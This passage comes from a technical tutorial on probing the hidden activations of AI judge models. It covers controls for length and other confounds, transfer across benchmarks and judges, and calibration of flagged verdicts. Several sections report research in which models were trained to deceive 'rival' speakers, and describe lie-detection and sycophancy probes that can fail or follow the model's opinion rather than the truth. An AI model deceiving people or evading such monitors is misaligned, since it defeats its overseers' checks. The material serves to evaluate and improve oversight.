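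After the correction, the residual-stream probe beats the order-averaged verdict by 0.230, down from 0.390, so it keeps 59% of its original gain. This comparison favours the probe, because surface features push the verdict below chance and the correction removes them from the probe. Measured against the shuffled-label score of 0.507 instead, the probe's gain falls from 0.339 to 0.179, so it keeps 53%. Slightly more than half of the original gain therefore can't be a linear effect of the nine features.

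### What the regression misses

The correction covers only the features that the experimenter measured. None of the features that Mukherjee and Sitaram name captures an answer's tone, so a probe that detected a confident tone could still pass the check. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) applied a similar correction with seven features to probes on maths answers, and point out two further limits. A linear regression leaves nonlinear effects in place. For example, a number that rises when an answer is unusually short or unusually long may have no linear relation to length. The regression can also remove useful information. If an instruction asks for one sentence and the longer answer ignores it, its length is part of what makes it worse.

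Correcting for a surface feature lowers a probe's score only slightly when the feature is a poor predictor. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, from the prompt alone, whether a model's program will pass its tests. Its AUROC was 0.881, and removing prompt length lowered it only to 0.842. A classifier using only prompt length reached 0.657, and three nonlinear ones did no better. Nonlinear baselines are worth checking for judges too, since a rule based on length may be slightly more complicated than "shorter is better".

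A regression that corrects for length can also make the probe less accurate on a dataset other than the one it was fitted on, because the relation between length and the activations may change. Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested it on the harder MATH dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.595 without the correction and 0.448 with it. The model's numerical precision and the limit on reply length also differed between the datasets, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Refitting the regression on the new data would need no human labels, because it predicts activations, but Gulati and Wunder did not test this.

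### Balancing the lengths

The experimenter can avoid the regression by balancing the comparisons, selecting them so that the shorter answer is better exactly half the time. If the shorter answer is better in 80 of 100 comparisons, the experimenter keeps the 20 where the longer answer is better and a random 20 of the other 80. A rule based only on which answer is shorter then scores 0.50.

On a length-balanced subset of LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe scored 0.684. The order-averaged verdict scored 0.482, about what a judge would get by always choosing the longer answer. The probe's score is close to the 0.686 from the regression. The regression assumes a linear relation, while balancing throws away data and controls only the feature it balances. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement makes it unlikely that either correction alone produced the result.

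### Shuffling the labels

Training a probe on shuffled labels tests whether it can score well when there is nothing to learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a related test for probes of grammar. They gave each word a fixed random label and trained a second probe to predict it, which the probe could do only by memorising. They call the difference between the two probes' accuracies selectivity. Linear probes had higher selectivity than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer them.

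Ordinary label shuffling won't expose a probe that detects length, because it also breaks the link between the labels and length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a stricter control for probes that might rely on an activation's position in the text. The experimenters shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, so position predicted the labels as well as before. All 50 of their probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

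The same method would work for length. Suppose answer A is shorter than answer B in 50 comparisons and longer in another 50. It is better in 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Shuffling the labels within each group preserves those proportions, so a probe that detects only length scores 0.80 on the real labels and about 0.80 on the shuffled ones, which shows no advantage. After an ordinary shuffle it would score about 0.50, and the difference of 0.30 would look like evidence of good judgment. Mukherjee and Sitaram's ordinary shuffle is a reasonable control for the corrected probes, which no longer have the length information, but it couldn't have validated the original score of 0.846.

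### When two labels always agree

None of these controls can show whether a probe detects the correct answer or the judge's verdict. Jayabahu studied a simple version of this problem in a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival asks the model for it. Under the rules, the model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite bit. The model replies with a letter, and each prompt randomly assigns letters to 0 and 1, so no letter always stands for the same bit.

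Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for following these rules until it gave the false answer in every rival trial tested, then trained a probe to predict the true bit using only ally trials. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same in those trials, so a probe for either one would have the same training data and end up with the same weights, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

In rival trials the two labels are opposites. If a probe ranks a pair of cases correctly for one label, it ranks them wrongly for the other. For any fixed probe tested on rival trials,

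AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

At the final layer, the ally-trained probe's AUROC averaged 0.006 for the true bit over three training runs, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Training had not erased the truth from the activations, though, because a probe trained on both ally and rival trials reached 1.000 for the true bit on the same activations in all three runs. It couldn't have reached that score with a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role, since the prescribed answer matches the truth for an ally and reverses it for a rival.

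An ally-trained probe can still work despite aliasing. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and ally-trained probes in those models scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. In most of the models that did deceive, the probe also worked at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones. But the experimenter can't tell from ally trials alone whether a probe will work on rival trials.

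Because the prompt states the bit, the successful probe may simply detect a copy of the input. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. There, the probe trained on both contexts stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B before rising to 1.000, which a direct copy wouldn't explain. However, no model deceived rivals reliably in that version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result. The probe trained on both contexts also had about 700 training examples, compared with about 350 for the ally-trained probe, and Jayabahu did not compare them with equal numbers. The 1.000 result shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but it's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

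### Eight comparisons with a biased judge

Jayabahu's experiments don't involve AI judges, so applying the argument to judges is an inference. If a developer trains a probe only on comparisons where the judge is right, "the better answer" and "the answer the judge chooses" are the same label. This could easily happen by accident, for example if the developer discards every comparison where the judge and the human rater disagree, assuming the label is noisy.

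In the invented example below, the first number in the activation tracks which answer is better and the second tracks which answer the judge will choose. Positive numbers indicate A. The judge is right in comparisons 1 to 4 and biased in 5 to 8. Each probe is the average activation when A is better minus the average when B is better (the difference-of-averages method).

| Comparison | Better answer | Verdict | Activation | Score from probe trained on 1–4 | Score from probe trained on 1–8 |
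|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | (1, 3) | 24 | 3 |
| 2 | A | A | (2, 4) | 34 | 6 |
| 3 | B | B | (−1, −3) | −24 | −3 |
| 4 | B | B | (−2, −4) | −34 | −6 |
| 5 | A | B | (1, −3) | −18 | 3 |
| 6 | A | B | (2, −4) | −22 | 6 |
| 7 | B | A | (−1, 3) | 18 | −3 |
| 8 | B | A | (−2, 4) | 22 | −6 |

Training on comparisons 1 to 4 gives the direction (3, 7). This probe is right in all four and would pass cross-validation on any number of similar cases. In comparisons 5 to 8 it makes the same mistake as the judge every time, so its AUROC is 0 for the better answer and 1 for the verdict. Training on all eight gives (3, 0), and this probe puts no weight on the verdict and is right every time.

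Training only on the judge's mistakes, comparisons 5 to 8, has the opposite flaw. It gives the probe (3, −7), which reverses the judge's verdict and gets comparisons 1 to 4 wrong.

Training on a few biased cases may not be enough. If only comparisons 5 and 7 are added to the first four, the probe's direction has equal weights on the two numbers, and the probe still follows the verdict in all four biased cases. Logistic regression with a weak penalty would do better here, because any weights that fit all six training cases also classify comparisons 6 and 8 correctly.

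The adversarial part of LLMBar comes close to the balance needed for this argument. The order-averaged verdict there is wrong about 54% of the time on average, so a probe that copied it would do badly and couldn't reach the scores of 0.846 and 0.686. On the easy part of RewardBench, the verdict is wrong in fewer than one in five comparisons, so a probe's high accuracy there is much weaker evidence that it detects anything besides the verdict.

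An experimenter with few biased cases could make more with the edits that Xu and colleagues used. These edits can change a verdict without changing the quality of the answers, so the original human label still applies. The edits, whether notes or changes in length, would have to favour the better answer as often as the worse one, or the probe could learn to detect the edit instead of correctness.

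### Correctness and the model's own opinion

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found that probes can measure whether a model thinks an answer is correct instead of whether it is correct. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors. Lu kept the questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, asked the model whether each answer was correct, and used only the cases where it was confident in its judgement.

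The test cases were correct answers that the model rejected and incorrect answers that it endorsed. Lu computed a direction from correctness labels alone, again as a difference of averages. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the model received the question about correctness, so the direction couldn't have come from the word "Yes" or "No".

A direction that tracked correctness would score the rejected correct answers higher. In all eight tests on the subject not used for fitting, the direction more often scored the endorsed incorrect answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.567 to 0.874. As in Jayabahu's game, its AUROC for correctness is one minus these values, or 0.126 to 0.433.

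The problem can arise even when the training data includes cases where opinion and correctness differ, as Lu's did. Using labels for both properties to separate them didn't reliably help. When Lu fitted and tested the separate correctness direction on the same subject, it beat chance for only one of the eight combinations of model and subject, Llama-3.1-8B on maths.

Lu selected confident judgments on questions with mixed results, so the finding is weak evidence of how often a model's belief conflicts with correctness in ordinary use. Lu also computed the directions as differences of averages, and a logistic probe trained for one task might do better. The finding is still directly relevant to judges, because a verdict is a model's opinion of an answer. Gulati and Wunder trained their probes on a model's assessment of its maths answers. They acknowledge that these probes may track the model's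 belief instead of correctness, and that they did not test cases where the two conflict.

Testing disagreements separately can also reveal information that an overall score misses. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. On the full test sets, the other model's activations generally worked about as well, because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. When only one of the two models was right, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in maths.

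### A safer choice of layer

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) offer more encouraging evidence in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob", such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high. They then trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model's answer matches the correct one, and tested them on Bob's.

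In the middle layers, the probes usually still tracked the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful contexts. In later layers, some probes tracked the model's output instead, much as Jayabahu's did.

Mallen and colleagues recommend choosing the earliest layer that is nearly as good as the best one. They subtract 0.5 from each layer's AUROC and take the first layer that reaches 95% of the highest result. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, for example, the experimenter would use the first layer to reach 0.88. This method doesn't require any cases where the model is wrong. It reduces the risk that the probe follows the model's opinion instead of correctness, but doesn't remove it. Lu's directions followed the model's opinion even when averaged over layers 40% to 80% of the way through the network.

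### Frozen and refitted probes

An experimenter may want to know whether a judge's activations still contain the right answer after the prompt is changed or the judge is trained further. If the experimenter fits a new probe for each condition, a different result could come from a change in the activations or a change in the probe.

Jayabahu compared 15 versions of the instruction that told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. A probe trained on a reference version and applied unchanged to the other 14 had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on rival trials. When Jayabahu instead refitted the probe on each version's ally trials, the AUROCs on that version's rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Taken alone, the low scores would suggest that some wordings reversed the model's representation of the truth. For one wording, both probes were perfect on new ally trials,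 but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe scored 0.986.

A frozen probe can miss information that a refitted one finds. A probe that Jayabahu trained on the game with a stated bit fell as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. Reporting both frozen and refitted results shows whether a difference depends on the refitting.

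### A checklist for judge probes

1. Shuffle the labels and refit the probe. A score well above 0.5 on held-out data points to a leak between training and test cases. Shuffle again within groups of similar length difference, and check that the real probe beats that score too.
2. Train a classifier on surface features alone, including a nonlinear one. If it matches the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence of better judgment. Remove those features by regression and report what remains.
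3. Test on subsets in which each important surface feature favours the better answer half the time. Balance the training data as well where there are enough labels.
4. Include training cases where the verdict is wrong, ideally as many as where it is right. Report accuracy separately for the two groups, because a probe that copies the verdict will score near 1 on one and near 0 on the other.
5. When comparing prompts or versions of a judge, apply one frozen probe to all of them and report its results beside those of the refitted probes.

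## Testing the probe on data it was not trained on

Cross-validation tests a probe on comparisons from the same collection as its training data. But people will use the probe on new questions, answers by newer models and perhaps an updated judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested two such changes by moving probes to other benchmarks and to other judges without new labels.

### From one benchmark to another

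The appendix gives a result of −0.29, without a unit or a baseline, for a probe trained on the adversarial part of LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2. The figures around it are changes in accuracy relative to the judge's own verdict, so this one probably is too. The average stated verdict scores 0.620 on RewardBench 2, which would put the transferred probe at about 0.33. If the baseline is instead a probe trained on RewardBench 2 itself, which scores 0.840, the transferred probe scores about 0.55, still below the verdict's 0.620.

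A score of 0.33 would mean that the probe had found a real pattern, but that the pattern is reversed on the new data. Answer length could cause this, because a probe that learned on LLMBar to favour short answers will be wrong most of the time if the better answers on RewardBench 2 are usually longer.

Training on more benchmarks barely helped. When Mukherjee and Sitaram left out each of the eight benchmarks in turn, the probe beat the verdict on only one. They also report that a probe pooled over several datasets gained 0.03 (interval 0.016 to 0.076) on a dataset left out of its training. They don't explain in the appendix how this procedure differs from the one that failed on seven benchmarks, so the gain is hard to interpret.

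Probes may transfer to new data better when they predict coarse judgments than when they predict fine ones. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B using one set of maths problems and tested them on another. Probes that predicted a score from 1 to 5 had F1 scores of only about 10% to 25% on the new set. Probes that separated good answers from bad ones reached about 35% to 62%, similar to their results on the original set. But guessing between two equally common classes gives an F1 score of about 50%, so some of these probes did no better than guessing.

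Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, had more success moving probes from JudgeBench to MT-Bench, with AUROCs of 0.685 to 0.853. Their probes predict whether swapping the two answers will change the judge's verdict. This is easier to transfer than a prediction of which answer is better, which depends on the raters and the task, because the label comes from the judge's own behaviour and means the same thing on every benchmark.

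### From one judge to another

A probe trained on one judge's residual stream can't be applied directly to another judge, because the vectors often differ in width and the same position has no shared meaning across models. Layer readouts are easier to compare because in every model each one is the log-odds of one verdict against the other.

Mukherjee and Sitaram fitted a probe on the layer readouts of 49 judges and applied it to the fiftieth without using that judge's labels. On LLMBar, the probe's accuracy was 0.077 higher than that of the new judge's own verdict, and the probe was more accurate than the verdict for 78% of judges. Its accuracy was 0.007 lower than the verdict's on JudgeBench and 0.031 lower on RewardBench 2. With answer length added, the probe's accuracy was 0.322 higher than the verdict's on LLMBar and 0.273 higher on RewardBench 2, but length alone predicts the label well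 on both, so the researchers don't count those gains as evidence about the activations.

They conclude that the readout transfers between judges but not between kinds of data. The claim about judges seems too strong. Reversing every order-averaged verdict on LLMBar would raise average accuracy by 0.088 and help 72% of judges, close to the 78% that the probe helped. The probe may therefore have learned little more than that judges tend to be wrong on this benchmark. A probe trained with the judge's own labels raised accuracy there by 0.275.

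### Where preference probes did transfer

Maiya and colleagues report much better transfer. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B using each of their six datasets and tested every probe on the other five. For each test dataset, the table shows the average F1 score over the five training datasets, with the range in brackets.

| Test dataset | Task | Labelled probes | Label-free probes |
|---|---|---|---|
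| NEWSROOM | News summaries | 0.70 (0.63–0.78) | 0.77 (all 0.77) |
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.68 (0.58–0.77) | 0.76 (all 0.76) |
| HANNA | Short stories | 0.66 (0.59–0.71) | 0.71 (0.70–0.71) |
| ROCStories | Story endings | 0.83 (0.71–0.99) | 0.99 (0.98–0.99) |
| MCTACO | Timing of events | 0.77 (0.67–0.96) | 0.95 (all 0.95) |
| CaTeRS | Order of events | 0.71 (0.62–0.77) | 0.78 (all 0.78) |

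Over all 30 transfers, the labelled probes average 0.73 and the label-free ones 0.83. It hardly matters which dataset a label-free probe is trained on, because the method finds nearly the same direction each time, apart from its sign. The directions of the labelled probes have little in common. Maiya and colleagues think that training with labels fits a probe to the details of one task, which helps on that task and hurts on others.

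The topics vary widely, but the judge and the contrast-pair format stay the same. The datasets were also not designed to make the worse answer look better, and Maiya and colleagues' probes did lose accuracy on the adversarial parts of LLMBar. The two studies also set different standards for success. Mukherjee and Sitaram required a transferred probe to beat the judge's verdict, while a probe with an F1 score of 0.70 might not beat it.

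A probe can seem to transfer better than it does when the training and test data share a format. *Rift* (2026) reports a lie-detection probe with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six transfers between geography, science and history, using 12 facts from each subject. The model's lies followed the same template in every subject, so the probe may have detected the template. *Rift* suggests a stricter test, which is to train the probe on one format of lie and test it on another.

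### Different directions for different tasks

Research on truth probes helps explain these failures. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. They used three models and seven datasets: four of general questions, one of biology questions and two of maths problems. Probes transferred well between the three datasets that mainly test factual recall, but lost accuracy between most other pairs.

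The researchers compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It was below 0.5 for most pairs but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two of the factual datasets. Pairs with more similar directions tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

They also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, so the nonzero weights show which of the 3,584 activation numbers each probe uses. Most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used, compared with over 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

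Varied training data did not solve the problem. Probes trained on six datasets did clearly worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The researchers then used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted sum of the other six probes' directions. This sum also did worse than the seventh dataset's own probe, so the missing direction was not a combination of the six. A more complex classifier, which routed each case to one of 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) likewise found that more complex probes don't consistently transfer better.

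A stricter cut-off can make a probe approve fewer wrong answers, but it can also make it reject many correct ones, and it can't fix a probe that ranks answers badly. Azizian and colleagues wanted their probes to approve at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. With the ordinary cut-off, the probes approved 34% on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method they tried reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then approved only 24% of the correct answers.

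### Rewording the same statements

A probe can also fail because the activations stop separating true from false. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by changing how statements looked without changing what they meant. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the truth value, and adjusted for that. They retrained the probe on each altered version, so any drop in performance can't be explained by a probe direction fitted to the original wording.

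For each altered dataset, they measured the probe's AUROC and the text's average perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. The slope of a line through these points shows how quickly the probe's AUROC falls as the text becomes less familiar to the model. On the original simple true-or-false statements, Llama 3.1 8B's probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The table gives the slopes for small neural-network probes.

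| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

The slopes are useful only for comparison, because their scale is unclear. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but some are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with one predictor. Haller and colleagues also conclude that accuracy declines for every model, but none of Gemma 3 4B's slopes is larger than its margin of error. The largest Llama model had the steepest decline, so a bigger judge won't necessarily be easier to probe on unusual text.

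Reading the output instead has the same problem. On the true-or-false statements, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B's stated judgments was −0.64, steeper than for either kind of probe. Translation was especially harmful, lowering the probe's AUROC considerably even though the translated text was no harder for the model to predict.

Negation had almost no effect on the retrained probes. This helps explain why Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes fail on negated sentences. They had trained their probes on sentences without negations, so the information was probably still in the activations but along a different direction. Retraining with new labels can fix that kind of failure, but it helps less when typos or translation have made true and false statements harder to separate along any direction.

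The choice of layer matters too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements without negations. From layer 4 onwards, these probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they called true statements false and false ones true. Probes in the middle layers handled both kinds. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer that is nearly as good as the best one, but here that rule would choose a layer that fails on negated statements.

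### Five kinds of truth

The results so far could mean either that models have no general representation of truth or that probes trained on one kind of data fail to find it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, set out to separate these possibilities. They built datasets of true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle
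- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*
- ethical, such as whether a described action is acceptable

Linear probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B's activations had an AUROC above 0.95 when tested on the same kind of data they were trained on. A probe trained on any one of the five kinds also transferred well to the other four.

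The same probes did barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic answers, which agree with a user at the expense of the truth. To collect such answers, the researchers first asked the model science and maths questions without context. They then asked again, adding a biography of a user with relevant expertise who had already chosen an answer. A response counted as sycophantic if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. Each sycophantic response had a control with the same question and biography, in which the user favoured a different answer and the model kept its original one.

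The probes also scored no higher than about 0.55 when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that dataset, a true statement counts as a lie because it breaks the instruction. A probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked obedience to the instruction would score near 1, so these probes tracked neither.

Ying and colleagues' probe, trained on all their datasets, did well on every one of them, including the sycophantic answers. Azizian and colleagues found that mixed training didn't help, but they tested on a dataset left out of the mixture, while Ying and colleagues tested on datasets included in it. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on all seven of their datasets, it did only slightly worse than one trained on the test task alone. Both studies suggest that one linear probe can handle many tasks if its training includes examples of each,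 but neither gives much reason to expect good results on a very different task.

The closest parallel to sycophancy for a judge is a prompt that reveals which answer the user prefers. Ying and colleagues probed a model's own answers, not its judgments of other answers, so the comparison to judges is an inference. Still, a probe trained only on neutral prompts could easily fail when the user has stated a preference, which is when an evaluator would most want an independent check.

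### Comparing two probes' directions

Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor way to compare probes. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 numbers at each position, but nearly all the variation in these datasets lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can have very different weights along the other directions without any effect on their predictions. The researchers therefore use a version that takes the variation into account:

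similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which shows how much each activation number varies and which ones vary together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the whole expression is the correlation between their scores on the test cases.

Suppose an activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes them look almost opposite. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes' weights differ only on the second number, which varies much less than the first, so they rank most cases in a similar order.

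Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary similarity accounted for 56%. Some of the low similarities that Azizian and colleagues reported may therefore reflect directions that don't affect the predictions. The transfer failures are still real, because the team measured them directly.

The formula is less useful for predicting transfer than the 98% suggests. It requires a probe trained on the new dataset, which takes labels, and an evaluator who has those labels can test the old probe directly. The close fit is also partly expected. Each dataset's own probe is nearly perfect on that dataset, so another probe will usually do well there only if the two probes' scores agree.

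### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first direction had an accuracy of at least 0.85 on every dataset, and the next few also performed well. After removing these shared directions, they could still find others that were accurate on one dataset and close to chance on the rest.

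An ordinary probe mixes general directions with ones specific to its training data, because training doesn't favor either kind when both fit that data equally well. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found the same problem in lie detectors for Llama-3.1-8B. The directions with the largest weights appeared to encode surface features of the training data. Restricting the probe to a few well-chosen principal components made it nearly as accurate on new data as a probe trained on that new data.

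Those components are hard to choose without labels from the new data. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component and rate how likely that component was to represent deception in general. In a test about insider trading, keeping the top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained on the new data, but in a test about deliberate underperformance it closed only 25%.

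The general direction was worse for steering than the specific ones. Ying and colleagues added directions to Llama-8B's activations while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the correct answer's advantage, meaning its log-probability minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. The specific directions increased this advantage by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects were small, changing the odds by about 5% and 7%. The researchers suggest that the general direction includes information about sycophancy, which is irrelevant to factual questions. The direction specific to sycophancy reduced the advantage even more.

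### The effect of post-training

Post-training uses instructions and human preferences to turn a model that predicts text into a chat model. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes transferred less well after this stage. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic answers. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of two Llama models. For the chat versions, it was 0.62 with 70 billion parameters and 0.59 with 8 billion. Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

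The researchers think this shift could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The experiment shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other. Even 0.74 is too low for a reliable detector, so the training data would still need sycophantic examples if a base model were the judge. The result is also a reason to retest a probe after any update to the judge, since further training can move the directions the probe depends on.

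### A transfer test for a judge probe

A random split of the data can't reveal most of these failures, because every topic and style appears in both halves. The alternative is to hold out whole groups:

1. **Topics.** Train on all subjects but one and test on the last, repeating this for each subject.
2. **Answer sources.** Test on answers from models that wrote none of the training answers. If one model wrote 80% of the better answers, a probe that recognises its style will score 0.80 on a random split and could fall to 0.50 on answers by other models.
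3. **Bias types.** Leave one surface feature out of the training data and test on it. The seven kinds of edit from Xu and colleagues would suit this, with a user's stated preference as an eighth.
4. **Prompt formats.** Change the wording of the question and the way the judge gives its verdict.

The evaluator should report the lowest score as well as the average. Even then, a good result applies only to the kinds of change that the test included. Ying and colleagues' probes would have passed a test that held out any one of the five kinds of truth, but they failed on sycophantic answers.

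For that reason, an evaluator also needs new labels whenever the data or the judge changes. Gulati and Wunder recommend the same for probes that predict a judge's errors, and also when the way the model is run changes. The sample can be small if the evaluator only wants to choose between the probe and the order-averaged verdict. Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements need labels.

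Suppose the probe and the verdict disagree on 60 of 200 new comparisons. A person labels those 60 and finds that the probe is right in 40 and the verdict in 20. The probe is 10 percentage points more accurate on this sample. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. A split of 33 to 27 would be too close to show which is more accurate. In that case, the evaluator could use the order-averaged verdict while collecting enough labels from the new data to train another probe.

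## Flagging doubtful verdicts instead of overruling them

When a probe disagrees with a judge's verdict, an evaluator can keep the verdict by default and flag the comparison for a person or a stronger judge to check.

Checking a verdict makes sense at a lower level of doubt than reversing it. When there are only two possible answers, reversing a verdict helps only if the verdict is more likely wrong than right. Suppose a probe estimates a 40% chance that a verdict is wrong. Reversing the verdict would lower the chance of a correct result from 60% to 40%, while a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would raise it to 90%. Whether the review is worth the effort depends on how accurate the probe's estimate is.

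### Predicting whether the verdict is right

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to estimate this chance. The judges write out their reasoning, including any doubts, before giving a verdict. Each probe takes as input the residual stream from a middle layer at the last token, and predicts whether the verdict is right rather than which answer is better. The training set was 4,000 comparisons, half with objectively correct answers and half with human preferences.

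Training minimises the squared error, also called the Brier score:

(1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the probe's confidence in a verdict, and y is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if not. Suppose a probe can't distinguish between the verdicts in a group, and 70% of them are right. Giving them all a confidence of 0.9 produces an average loss of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Giving them all 0.7 produces an average loss of 0.21, the lowest possible, so training pushes the probe's confidence toward the fraction of verdicts that are right.

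The researchers compared the probe with the judge's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, and with the share of ten sampled verdicts that agree. The probe needs one run, so it takes about a tenth of the compute that sampling does.

### Calibration error

Confidence is well calibrated if verdicts with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a set of verdicts departs from this. The experimenter groups the verdicts into bins by confidence, here 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and computes

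ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 45 right, then gives 40 verdicts with a confidence of 0.65 and gets 24 right. Its accuracies are 0.75 and 0.60, which are 0.20 and 0.05 below its confidence. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

The table shows Radharapu and colleagues' results for Llama 70B. The probe's training data came from PPE and included no examples from JudgeBench or RewardBench.

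| Dataset | Judge's accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten samples | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.60 to 0.75, by subject | 0.131 | 0.208 | 0.025 |
| PPE, preferences | 0.66 | 0.121 | 0.226 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | 0.64 | 0.145 | 0.243 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.89 | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.067 |

On RewardBench, the probe was worse calibrated than stated confidence for Llama 70B and for the five other judges in the main comparison. The researchers attribute this to the probe being conservative. Judges tend to overstate their confidence, which does little harm on an easy dataset where they are usually right. The researchers add that a cautious estimate may be preferable in medicine or law, where accepting a wrong verdict is harmful.

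The training data probably contributed to this caution. Llama 70B was right about 66% of the time on PPE, so the probe learned from a judge that was often wrong. The probe did adjust to the easier questions on RewardBench. Its average confidence there must have been at least about 0.82, because the ECE can't be smaller than the difference between overall accuracy and average confidence.

A low ECE doesn't show that a probe can tell wrong verdicts from right ones. Giving every verdict a confidence of 0.66, without using the activations, would produce an ECE of about 0.02 on JudgeBench, better than the probe's 0.077, but identical scores can't separate doubtful verdicts from safe ones. AUROC measures how well scores separate them. On JudgeBench, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges. For Llama 70B, the probe and the stated confidence both had an AUROC of 0.58, so the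 probe was no better at picking out errors, although its estimates were better calibrated.

### Reviewing one comparison in ten

Suppose a judge makes 1,000 comparisons and gets 700 right, about the rate for order-averaged verdicts on MT-Bench. The evaluator sends the 100 most doubtful ones to a person. If f is the share sent for review, h the reviewer's accuracy and a the verdict's accuracy on the comparisons sent, then

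accuracy after review = accuracy before + f × (h − a)

The table assumes that the probe's scores for right and wrong verdicts follow two bell curves of equal width, so a can be worked out from the AUROC. Accuracy before review is 70.0% in every row.

| Probe's AUROC | Wrong verdicts among the 100 | Accuracy after, reviewer right 90% of the time | Accuracy after, reviewer right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
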